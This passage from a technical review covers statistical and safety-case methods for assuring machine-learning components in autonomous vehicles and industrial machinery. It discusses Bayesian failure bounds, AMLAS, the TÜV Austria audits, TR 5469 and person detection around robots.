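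**Confidence ≥ θ(1 − e)ⁿ / [θ(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]**

Zhao and colleagues prove a general theorem that also covers runs with failures, and this is its failure-free case. Setting *e* = 0 gives the version for a component that may be entirely fault-free. For a target of 0.001, the results are:

| Prior belief | Confidence after 1,000 failure-free demands | Failure-free demands needed for 95% |
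|---|---|---|
| 90% that it is fault-free | 96% | 747 |
| 90% that it fails at most once in 10,000 demands | 95.7% | 830 |
| 50% that it is fault-free | 73% | 2,943 |
| 10% that it is fault-free | 23% | 5,140 |
| None | 0 | No number is enough |

The last row is zero because an assessor who makes no prior commitment has not ruled out a prior that puts all the probability just above 0.001, and no number of passes can shift that prior. In the rows for fault-freeness, 1,000 passes multiply the odds by the same factor of about 2.7, so those rows differ only because their priors differ.

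At even odds, the requirement is almost the same as the 2,995 tests required by the failure-free test rule. The demands must still come from the operating profile. The claim is still about an average, so the person detector that missed wheelchair users at dusk would satisfy this target.

### Justifying the belief for a neural network

An expert might reasonably judge a shutdown function to be completely correct if its design is simple and parts of it have been formally verified. Bishop and colleagues expect experts to be more comfortable with that judgement than with the claim that a system too complex to be correct nevertheless fails extremely rarely. A neural network needs the second kind of claim. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) argue for assuming that such a classifier always has a failure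 probability above zero, because errors persisted in an evaluation of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets.

Replacing zero with a small *e* raises the number of demands in the table only from 747 to 830, but no amount of testing can then support a claim stronger than *e*. Justifying the 90% belief is harder. Showing by testing alone, at 90% confidence, that a component fails at most once in 10,000 demands takes 23,025 failure-free tests, nearly eight times as many as the plain rule requires for the original target of 0.001. The belief therefore reduces the total testing needed only if it rests mostly on other evidence.

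Salako and Muhammad suggest using independent test results, robustness analyses, development records and experience with comparable systems as evidence. Structured interviews can turn experts' views of this evidence into probabilities. NUREG-1150, a US study of nuclear risk, used such interviews for quantities without enough data. An assessor who uses test results as part of this evidence cannot also count them among the *n* demands.

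For vehicles, Zhao and colleagues would base much of the belief on a separate safety monitor that can stop the car. The monitor could be simple and free of machine learning, so engineers could verify it by established methods. Bishop and colleagues are less hopeful about ordinary cars on public roads, where dangerous situations may be hard to detect. A monitor's effectiveness also depends on which situations the vehicle gets into, so nobody can estimate it separately from the vehicle.

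### Driverless cars and the RAND calculation

In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the failure-free rule, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Other claims would require hundreds of billions of miles, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide sufficient evidence.

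Zhao and colleagues used the same human fatality rate and the same target, so their mileages are for a hypothetical car. They assumed that the developer aimed for a car a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who was 90% confident beforehand that the developer had succeeded would need only 69 million fatality-free miles, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million, considerably more than RAND's figure. The driverless-car company Waymo had driven just over 20 million miles on public roads at the time, though driverless fleets have travelled much further since.

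Once deaths have occurred, the 90% belief no longer reduces the mileage required. For a claim of 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, with 43 deaths on the record, the classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles and the conservative one requires 79 billion. The larger figure depends on the further assumption that no car can have a fatality rate below 10⁻¹⁵ a mile, because a tyre or an engine may always fail. The least favourable prior places the good car at exactly this floor, where 43 deaths would be almost impossible, so it takes an enormous mileage to outweigh them. With a floor of 10⁻¹², the same formula gives about 45 billion miles. The result is therefore quite sensitive to a floor that nobody can measure.

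For a less demanding use, such as a farm vehicle in a restricted area with a target of one failure in a thousand miles, the 90% belief reduces the required distance to less than a thousand miles. The method is most useful for targets like this one, which a developer could also reach through longer testing alone.

### New software and new surroundings

Zhao and colleagues extended the method so that an old record can be applied to a retrained network. They added a second partial belief, a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old. The same mathematics covers a move to another city.

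Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles that its own claim required. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the whole record carries over and the new version needs no miles of its own. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new version needs 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than twice as many as the old version, because the assessor has no direct belief about the new version's safety, only an uncertain comparison with the old one.

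An extremely long failure-free record for the old version can even weaken the case for the new version. It suggests that the old version was close to perfect, which leaves more room for the new one to be both worse and unsafe.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the idea to a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving with unchanged software. In the example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and this difference supports a 90% belief that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

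Another approach is to extrapolate a trend. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, when a human driver took over from the software. They recommend using forecasts from these models to plan tests. The forecasts are poor evidence of safety, because human drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes overlook a danger. A single bad update can also break the trend, and the forecast would not reflect the change until the next failure.

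### Tests that resemble each other

The bound assumes that demands are independent, but successive moments of driving are not. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor state how doubtful this assumption is. They found, in an example of a nuclear protection system, that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

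Salako and Muhammad show the effect for a classifier whose chance of failure depends on the previous outcome. As failure-free decisions accumulate, confidence first rises, but if the assessor has any doubt that outcomes are independent, it later falls towards zero. This is because a classifier that fails in long, infrequent bursts, perhaps whenever it snows, can go much longer without a failure than one that fails rarely but at scattered moments, even if its overall failure rate is too high. A very long failure-free run therefore starts to suggest that the classifier fails in bursts.

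This reversal cannot reduce confidence below the prior belief that the system is fault-free, because a fault-free system passes every test, however similar the tests are. This lower limit does not help with vehicles. Because vehicle software is known to fail, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) assumes a failure rate above zero and aims for "safe enough" instead of perfection.

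### Releasing a system in stages

Aircraft makers face a similar shortage of evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) compares about a thousand test flights before certification with the 100 million or more flights that an aircraft type may eventually make. The tests cannot support confidence in all of those flights, but they may support confidence in the first six months of operation with a small fleet. If those months pass safely, they become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet.

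Bishop and colleagues turned this into a calculation of how much future operation has, say, a 95% chance of passing without a mishap, rather than a bound on the failure rate. They call that amount the confidence horizon. With a prior belief of 92% in fault-freeness, the horizon is five times as long as the operation so far. At 82% the two are equal, and at 50% the horizon is only a fifth as long.

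A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. In one example, five vehicles operate at a restricted site for two years. Those 120 vehicle-months allow 600 more. If the factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet uses up the 600 in about ten months. Starting with three a month for the first year keeps the horizon above 15 months. A regulator could use such figures to set production limits.

The first stage has no earlier operation as evidence, so its risk depends only on the prior. For ordinary cars, which cannot credibly be assumed free of faults, Bishop and colleagues offer only an approximation for early trials. An assessor who is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres, and who accepts a 10% risk of a mishap, could allow one test car for a month, then three for the next month. The assessor's remaining 20% is for the possibility that the car is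 far worse, and people on the road during the first month are exposed to that risk.

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept a similar risk more openly. In their approach, the developer shows that expected safety is acceptable, admits that actual safety may be worse, and relies on feedback after release to reduce the uncertainty quickly. The confidence horizon adds a limit on how much driving is done before the next review.

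### When the log differs from what happened

All these calculations take the operating record as correct. Salako and Muhammad studied records that give the number of failures but not their type. Their example is a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger.

The missing detail makes no difference if there have been no failures, but it can matter a great deal after just one. If the assessor has assumed a minimum for the total failure rate but not for each type, the least favourable prior can give a good monitor a zero rate for the type of error that has just occurred. That error then rules out the good monitor, and confidence drops to zero and stays there however long the monitor continues to operate. With a minimum for each type, confidence can recover, but slowly. After about 9 × 10¹¹ failure-free decisions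 and one failure, the monitor needs about 10¹³ more failure-free decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as a calculation that ignores the types would require. To stay conservative with an incomplete log, the assessor can repeat the calculation for every possible mix of errors and use the lowest result.

Part of the record depends on simulation. When the monitor brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to simulate it to decide whether the braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad do not model mistakes in those decisions. Their failure rates are per classification, and they do not convert them into accidents per mile or hour.

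### Does the prior hide the judgement?

IEC 61508 grants systematic capability on the basis of listed measures that an independent person can check. A prior of 90% has no such list to support it, yet raising the prior from 50% to 90% reduces the number of tests a developer needs from 2,943 to 747. The prior could therefore reintroduce the judgement that the standard was meant to constrain, and the use of a theorem could make that judgement look objective.

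Proponents of the method reply that assessments have always depended on this judgement. The experts at Sizewell B relied on it without stating it, and Bishop and colleagues note that IEC 61508 does not address how confident anyone should be that a system achieves its SIL. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where thorough assessments before operation were badly wrong.

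Strigini (2025) illustrates how unstated doubt can conceal risk. If 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight and the other 10% have 10⁻², a passenger on a new type accepts a risk of about one in a thousand. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the type is among the 10%, which a safety case omits if it reports only the 10⁻⁷ figure.

Salako and Muhammad explain in their earlier paper that the assessor actually believes only the partial statements, and that the least favourable prior is the most cautious reading of them. They add that the prior is cautious only for a particular claim, statistical model and set of evidence. An assessor who uses the least favourable prior for one measure, such as confidence in a bound, to calculate another, such as the expected failure rate, may get an optimistic answer.

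This reply answers the charge of hiding, since anyone can challenge a 90% figure stated in the safety case. It does not supply the discipline, because the mathematics provides no way to check whether 90% is right. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking it against the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved as good as their assessors had believed. EPRI's review of SC 3 platforms is a step towards such a record for conventional software. For neural networks, such a record would require many products built by the same process and left unchanged for years, and most developers do not work that way.

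Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation with every prior that someone could reasonably defend. If a component has passed 3,000 independent demands, the assessor can be 95% confident that its failure probability is at most 0.001 whether the prior is 50% or 90%, and does not have to settle which is right. If it has passed only 800, the claim depends on the development evidence, and the assessor has to examine that evidence as closely as under Route 1S.

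## Safety-case templates for machine-learning components

An assessor can check the development evidence for conventional software against the measures listed for Route 1S. The developer of a learned component can follow a published safety-case template, which sets out the claims to make and the evidence each one needs.

The main template is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains it. York designed AMLAS for all industries, while some other templates serve only one, such as a five-part argument for driverless trains.

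### The six stages of AMLAS

An AMLAS safety case is a tree of claims. The top claim, that the component meets its safety requirements, branches into smaller claims until each one rests on a document, such as a test report. York provides a partly blank tree for each of six stages, and the developer fills in the blanks while building the component.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Statistical results |
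|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the system places on it, in a stated environment | Hazard analysis; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Tolerable rates of misses and false alarms |
| 2. Requirements | The model's requirements correctly express those of the component | Expert review or simulation | Thresholds for performance and robustness |
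| 3. Data | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model | Reasons for the data requirements; checks of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance | Number of samples per class and condition |
| 4. Learning | The developers built the model in a suitable way | Log of design decisions and reasons; internal tests | Scores for choosing between candidate models |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that the developers never used | Independent tests; mathematical proofs where feasible | Scores on the verification data |
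| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the real system | Log of assumptions; integration tests; plans for monitoring | The same scores on the final hardware |

Developers usually go through the stages more than once. For example, if verification shows that the model fails in fog, they may have to change the requirements, collect more foggy images and train again.

The verification data must come from people independent of the developers. Unlike the training data, these data need not be balanced, because the testers should look for realistic cases likely to cause failures. The component's score on these data therefore does not estimate its probability of failure in ordinary use.

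### A stop-sign requirement from hazard to deployment

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a camera-based detector for stop signs. The hazard is that the vehicle misses a sign and drives into a junction. The safety engineers first decide how many missed signs per thousand miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They then translate this limit into a requirement for a single sign, taking into account the many successive frames in which the camera sees it and the distance the vehicle needs to brake. The detector must detect any stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. Two more requirements limit false detections to 1% of frames and errors in position to 1.2 metres.

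In the second stage, the three requirements become one threshold for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard score combines misses, false detections and the accuracy of the predicted position. The model must also meet this threshold across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

The data requirements are therefore that the images resemble those from the vehicle's camera, show British road signs and cover every viable combination of the listed conditions. In the example, the available images come from Germany, so the developers have to remove signs that do not exist in Britain. Too few of the images show heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones.

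They then train many candidate models, several of which meet the requirements on the internal test data, and choose the one with the best balance between misses and false alarms. To verify the model, the testers increase the simulated fog until the score falls below 0.90. In the illustration, this happens at a fog level of 0.5 on an artificial scale, so the developer can argue that the model is robust if the fog in normal operation stays below that level. Finally, the vehicle's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's numbers less precisely, so the testers repeat the verification on that hardware.

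An assessor can follow this argument and question each step. The weakest step is probably the one that combines three requirements into one score, because a low false-alarm rate can offset too many misses. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that the developer must show that a score of 0.90 is enough to meet all three requirements, but they do not do the calculation. If the testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector could also meet the 95% figure while missing one of every twenty signs in all of its frames.

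Coverage is another difficulty. The listed conditions have 1,728 combinations, though some are not viable. By the failure-free test rule, showing a detection rate of 95% at 95% confidence takes 59 images without a miss for each combination, or about 102,000 images for all of them. AMLAS lets the developer decide how many are enough.

AMLAS addresses systematic faults through activities that look for causes, such as the hazard analysis, the list of difficult conditions, the checks for gaps and wrong labels in the data, and the deliberately difficult verification tests. Repeating the tests on the final hardware also addresses a specific cause, the loss of precision. The internal test results mostly just provide another score, and the verification results would do the same if the testers only drew more images of the same kind.

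Monitoring after deployment can reveal faults that test scores do not show. Researchers applied AMLAS to a prostate cancer diagnosis system that is now in clinical use, where a new hazard emerged. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue, and a classification test would count that case as a success.

Researchers have also used AMLAS for sepsis treatment, emergency braking and wildfire alerts, and it has informed guidance for the English health service. These uses show that developers can apply the method, but not that an assessor would accept the result. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating it and list several open questions, including how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds. AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples,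 though *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to models that learn by trial and error.

### A failure probability built from cells

AMLAS does not produce an overall failure probability. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose a way to calculate one in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. To make Pai's sum over all inputs manageable for a classifier, they group the inputs into *m* small cells:

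**λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ, summed over cells *i* = 1 to *m***

Here λ is the overall failure probability, Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier gets an input from that cell wrong.

The analyst divides the input space into cells smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different labels, so that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer. The analyst then estimates from operating data how often inputs fall in each cell, generates random variants inside it and counts the component's errors on them.

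Suppose there are only three cells, each around one picture of a stop sign, and the analyst tests 10,000 variants in each:

| Cell | Share of inputs | Errors in 10,000 variants | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 90% | 10 | 0.0009 |
| Rain | 9% | 100 | 0.0009 |
| Fog | 1% | 2,000 | 0.0020 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.0038 |

Fog makes up 1% of the inputs but contributes more than half of the failure probability. If the input shares are exactly right, the 97.5% upper bound on λ is about 0.0044. If the share of fog has a standard error of half a percentage point, the bound rises to about 0.0058. More tests would hardly lower this bound, because most of the uncertainty now comes from the share of fog.

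### What the cell model found

Dong and colleagues first tried the method on a challenge from the train maker Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier labels points in a square. They divided the square into 62,500 cells and estimated a failure probability of 0.49%, compared with the classifier's ordinary test error of 1.8%. On two other artificial datasets, they estimated 0.83% where the test error was 8.0%, and 0.52% where it was 0.79%.

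Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the classifiers' robustness against small changes in the input. An assessor should be more cautious. If the test points come from the operating profile, the ordinary test error estimates the same probability, and it was higher than the method's estimate every time. One possible reason is that the method takes the classifier's majority answer as correct in cells with no labelled data, so a cell that the classifier always gets wrong counts as one that it always gets right. This would hide the kind of fault that systematic capability concerns. Dong and colleagues admit that the assumption is strong where such cells exist, and suggest paying people to label more data.

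The published confidence bounds also need checking. The bound for the Siemens data is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate, but the paper's formula gives about 0.88% with the listed variance of 0.000004. The formula gives the published bound only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation, not the variance.

Images are much harder to assess than points in a square because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image into a few numbers, estimate the operating profile from those, and test a random selection of cells around existing images. They also weight each selected cell by its estimated frequency. If the dataset already follows the operating profile, this weighting appears to count common inputs twice, which would make rare failures look even rarer.

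In one case study, a simulated underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and an oil barrel. Training on deliberately disturbed images reduced the estimated failure probability. The team also traced how a wrong classification could lead to a collision. It had no established limit to compare the failure probability with, because it had no records of how well human divers or remote operators did the same job. In another study, a wheeled robot had to recognise five traffic signs. The same kind of training reduced its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make a system less reliable overall.

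They acknowledge several limits. Developers often collect training data in equal amounts per class, so the data do not show how often each input occurs in use, and the future profile may be unknown. Estimating a profile for high-dimensional inputs from sparse data remains difficult, as does deciding the right answer for unlabelled inputs. The method also assumes that errors in the different estimates are independent, which is hard to justify.

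The cell model is more informative than a test score where it tests new variants of known images, because this can find errors that the original test set missed. The weighting step only turns the errors into a probability and does not find any itself.

### One argument for effort and another for the number

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, argue in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* that a learned component, unlike conventional software, should have a numerical failure target. They reason that some systematic faults will remain in any learned component, that these faults contribute to the failure rate of the whole safety function, and that analysts have good methods for estimating how often inputs will trigger them.

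Their safety case has two lines of argument: the developer has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable by avoiding and removing faults, and the failure probability is below a numerical target. A developer needs both because a careful process may still miss the target, and a developer may meet a lenient target while leaving faults that would take little effort to fix.

For the numerical line, Kläs and colleagues use a stop-sign recogniser for German roads. It may miss a sign without warning with a probability of at most 0.002, and the developer has to show this with 99.99% confidence. On 100,000 test images, that means fewer than 149 misses. They then add other influences one at a time, which changes the limit that the test results have to meet:

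| Added to the calculation | Limit for the failure probability in testing |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0020 |
| 0.05% of use is outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 |
| A monitor catches at least 30% of failures | 0.0021 |
| A GPS check detects most use outside Germany | 0.0025 |
| 0.1% of the test images have wrong labels | 0.0015 |

Where evidence is missing, the calculation cautiously assumes that the recogniser always fails outside its intended conditions and that every wrong label hides a failure. The wrong labels alone would reduce the permitted number of misses from 148 to 63. Kläs and colleagues also recommend software that detects unfamiliar inputs but give it no numerical credit, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions.

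This is clearly better than quoting a test score, because the developer must quantify problems that a safety case might otherwise mention only in words. The result is still an average, however, so all 148 permitted misses could be signs partly covered by snow. Only the argument about practicable risk reduction would require the developer to investigate this. That argument is the closest to systematic capability, but Kläs and colleagues work out only the numerical one in detail.

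### Context, evidence and inference

A safety case can be complete but unconvincing. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) use the example of a pedestrian detector to examine three places where a safety case's argument may be weak.

The context consists of the assumptions about the system and its surroundings. A developer may add a monitor that recognises unusual images, but this requires a precise definition of the images the detector will normally see.

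The evidence may be incomplete or unsuitable. A list of the kinds of pedestrian a detector should recognise depends on human judgement and may omit, for example, somebody carrying a large mirror. Tests of the monitor have a similar problem because unusual inputs are rare and hard to define.

The inference is the step from the evidence to the claim. A developer may show that a network tolerates image noise and conclude that it is safe, when its dangerous misses have another cause. In the AMLAS example, the testers could measure the effect of simulated fog very precisely without knowing whether real fog has the same effect. More simulated tests would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove that uncertainty.

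Burton and Herd do not combine these doubts into one confidence score, because the inputs would be subjective. They recommend simplifying the task so that its safety is easier to argue. For example, a vehicle could stop for every obstacle, whether or not it is a person, or operate only in a restricted environment. Where that is not possible, the developer has to analyse the causes of errors and keep collecting field observations.

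Their argument formally excludes systematic faults, which they leave to a separate part of the safety case. This is largely a difference in terminology, because they follow ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that classifies a missed pedestrian as a limitation of the function rather than a fault, even if the same conditions always cause the miss. A developer who uses their structure still needs a conventional argument about programming errors in the surrounding software.

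*CUBICS* (2026) presents a way to collect the field observations. The component runs in shadow mode, where it processes real inputs but cannot affect the vehicle. The developer keeps a separate performance estimate for each type of situation, which comes closer to answering the question about wheelchair users at dusk than an overall average does. According to *CUBICS*, nobody in current industrial practice normally has complete statistical evidence for a whole system, and nobody requires it. Safety cases combine figures for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest.

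### What TÜV Austria's auditors found

The inspection company TÜV Austria has audited learned components already in use. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) describes the company's first approach, for supervised learning in low-criticality applications. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the current audit catalogue, which covers software security, ethics, data privacy and 13 areas of functional requirements, from defining the task to handling failures.

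The catalogue requires a statistical definition of the application domain. The developer must describe the intended use, the technical requirements for the inputs and the exact procedure for drawing test samples, so that others can repeat the test. The developer also sets minimum performance requirements based on the risks, and tests whether the component meets them on independent samples that the development team has never seen.

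Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate why the sampling procedure matters, using a system that looks for scratches on metal parts. In production, 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red. If the system judged 85% of the blue parts correctly but only 5% of the red ones, its accuracy would be 69% on a random sample from production and 45% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. Both figures are correct, so an accuracy figure means little unless the developer states how the sample was drawn.

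The auditors' list of typical mistakes includes several that make test results invalid. Some developers put images from the same video into both the training and test data, or processed the whole dataset before splitting it, which leaked information from the test data into training. Some test sets were too small to support a confident conclusion, and some developers did the statistical tests wrongly or not at all.

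Other mistakes were mismatches between the data and the intended use, such as training and testing a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland when it was meant for all of Europe, or imitating operating conditions with image filters instead of photographing them. The AMLAS example relies on synthetic images of heavy rain and on German images for British roads, so a developer who copied it without further checks might well receive the same criticism.

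The most relevant finding for systematic capability is that some developers examined unusual cases, found signs of systematic shortcomings and ignored them because overall performance seemed good enough.

*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) reports that even advanced developers had great difficulty implementing and documenting the catalogue's requirements. TÜV AUSTRIA still restricts the certificate to supervised learning.

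Schweighofer and colleagues state that the certification scheme is not accredited and does not replace the official assessment that the EU's AI Act requires for some high-risk systems, though they expect it to meet the coming standards. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) adds that the full catalogue is not public, so other auditors cannot use it directly.

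## Person detection around industrial machines

Factories usually protect people from dangerous machines with cages and light barriers, and by running robots below full speed. A camera with a learned person detector could let people and robots share the same floor, with the machine stopping only when somebody comes near. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes how such a detector was developed at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute. The robot arm stands in a hall where workers carry tool boxes and automated vehicles deliver goods. It has to stop for a person but keep working when only a vehicle approaches. A light barrier reacts to both in the same way, so the designers wanted a component that could tell them apart.

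Machine builders first assess risk under ISO 12100, then assign each safety function a performance level (PL) under ISO 13849-1. The levels run from PL a to PL e, the most demanding. Like a SIL, each level limits dangerous failures per hour, for example to 10⁻⁵ for PL b and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for PL c.

### What the current rules say

The software part of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence for fault correction in its table of architecture techniques. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, report that the standard does not recommend AI for this purpose because the software would reconfigure itself dynamically. A frozen person detector neither corrects faults nor reconfigures itself, so the entry hardly applies to it. Morikawa and Matsubara nevertheless believe that current standards rule out machine learning in other ways, for instance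 by not allowing a design with an explicit probability of failing its safety requirements.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, acknowledges that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It concludes that safety functions containing AI need additional attention to systematic capability. TR 5469 is a technical report, so nobody has to comply with it, but Ladkin points out that courts treat such documents as a guide to professional practice.

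India has adopted the text unchanged, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It classifies AI by how far existing standards can deal with the technology:

| Class | Definition | Part of a person detector | Position in a safety function |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Developers can build and review it under existing standards | The software libraries that run the network | Existing standards apply |
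| II | Existing standards cover it only partly, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods | The network, if suitable methods exist | Existing standards plus the additional methods |
| III | Existing standards do not cover it, and no known methods fill the gap | The network, if they do not | No known way to reduce the risk enough |

A separate scale classifies AI by its use. Level A1 is for AI that can make automated decisions in a safety-related system, such as a detector that stops a robot arm. Level A2 covers uses such as diagnostics, where the AI makes no such decisions. The B levels are for development tools, level C for AI with only an indirect influence on a safety function, and level D for AI with none. At every level except D, the classification allows only training during development. It therefore excludes a detector that keeps learning on the factory floor.

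TR 5469 says that deep-learning models are likely to be in Class II or Class III, but it leaves open the most important question, which is which of the two applies. The network belongs in Class II if its developer can find methods that give enough confidence in it, so the developer still has to find those methods before placing it there.

An annex goes through the techniques in IEC 61508-3 one by one. Coding standards suit the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the network, and formal verification is hardly possible for a whole AI system. Probabilistic testing is applicable if the developer defines a target probability and systematically specifies a test set with the aim of completeness. A random sample from ordinary operation would not qualify as such a test set. According to the annex, it is also hard to write a complete requirement for detecting pedestrians, and a person in a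 wheelchair is an example of a case that is difficult to cover. However, the annex is for Class I elements, so a technique marked as applicable is not necessarily sufficient for the network.

A more binding document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being drafted as a technical specification in several parts, so developers cannot yet claim conformity with it. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside the existing functional-safety standards. According to BSI, the British standards body, the working group includes experts from both the AI committee and the functional-safety committee. The examples in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* had reached committee draft, and the period for votes and comments closed on 11 April 2026.

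European Union law will change before the specification is likely to settle the technical questions. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require a third party to assess safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. The rule clearly covers a detector that continues to learn in use, the kind TR 5469 excludes from safety functions. It is less clear whether a network frozen before delivery counts as self-evolving. A manufacturer of a frozen detector would be wise to settle this with an assessor early, because the answer determines whether a third party must accept the test results.

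### Two objections to the approach in TR 5469

Ladkin argues that the architecture described in TR 5469 does not fit all uses of AI. In the version Ladkin quotes, a model holds knowledge about the application and a conventional algorithm consults it, for example to make a prediction. Existing standards can then be applied to the algorithm. Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive flight control, which NASA tested on a modified F-15. The neural network was part of the controller and changed the commands to the control surfaces, so there was no harmless conventional algorithm between the AI and the aircraft.

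The published text differs from that quotation. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the two parts are a model and its parameters, and the model computes an output from the parameters and the inputs. This fits a neural network in a controller better. But some adaptive controllers also learn during flight, and the classification does not provide for them in a safety function, so Ladkin's conclusion that TR 5469 does not adequately address adaptive control still seems right.

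The objection matters less for a frozen detector that reports whether a person is present. It is more useful here to follow Ladkin's advice on safety analysis and find out which inputs the rest of the system relies on the model to classify, and whether the model classifies them accurately. For the robot arm, these are the images showing a person the arm could hit if the detector missed them.

Experts in ExamAI, a German research project on testing and auditing AI, see assurance cases, which are essentially safety cases, as an alternative to fixed tables of measures. A table works well if engineers know from experience which measures prevent which faults, but they have much less of that experience with neural networks than with conventional software. In an assurance case, the developer can choose other measures and explain why they are enough.

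The disadvantage is that the assessor has to judge each explanation individually, which takes longer than checking a table. A template such as AMLAS makes the explanations easier to compare. TR 5469 partly takes this approach, because under it developers of AI outside Class I derive their own acceptance criteria and fit them into an overall argument.

### Fraunhofer's detector and the nine frames

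Because no machinery standard explained how to develop a learned safety function, Kurzidem and colleagues used a lifecycle from the car industry. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) covers everything from safety requirements and data to the evidence for an assurance argument. The developers define requirements, collect data, choose a model, measure its performance and look for ways to reduce the effect of its errors. They repeat these steps until the evidence is sufficient.

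The top requirement was that a forceful collision between the arm and a person should be improbable. The team derived from this a requirement that the network's rate of missed people be sufficiently low within the operational design domain. The domain covers lighting, dust, the layout of the hall and the people in it, including a walking speed of up to 1.6 metres a second. Three ceiling cameras recorded the area from different angles.

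The test set had 2,520 frames with 7,532 annotations of people, and the detector missed 1,897 (about 25%). The team deliberately included difficult cases, such as people partly hidden or fully covered. They interpreted "sufficiently low" as PL b, with fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, and concluded that the network did not meet the requirement on its own.

They then considered combining successive frames. If the arm stops whenever the detector finds a person in at least one of *n* frames, the system misses that person only if the detector fails *n* times in a row. With independent errors, nine frames are enough:

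**0.2518⁹ ≈ 0.000004, which is less than 0.00001**

Kurzidem and colleagues state that this holds only if the frames are statistically independent and there are no systematic errors. Their results do show systematic errors, because the detector had trouble with a person bending down to tie a shoe and with a person mostly hidden behind a box. If one person in a hundred is in a position that the detector never recognises, the system will miss at least 1% of people, however many frames it combines.

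Combining frames also takes time. At ten frames a second, nine frames last 0.9 seconds, and a person at the maximum walking speed covers about 1.4 metres in that time. The designer has to add that distance to the space around the arm.

The team's other measures address the causes more directly. A person hidden behind a box from one angle may be visible to another camera. For unusual poses, the team added a conventional motion detector, which does not depend on a person's appearance. It may still miss someone who is crouching motionless, and it also reacts to vehicles. If every movement stopped the arm, the system would lose the advantage that justified using the learned detector.

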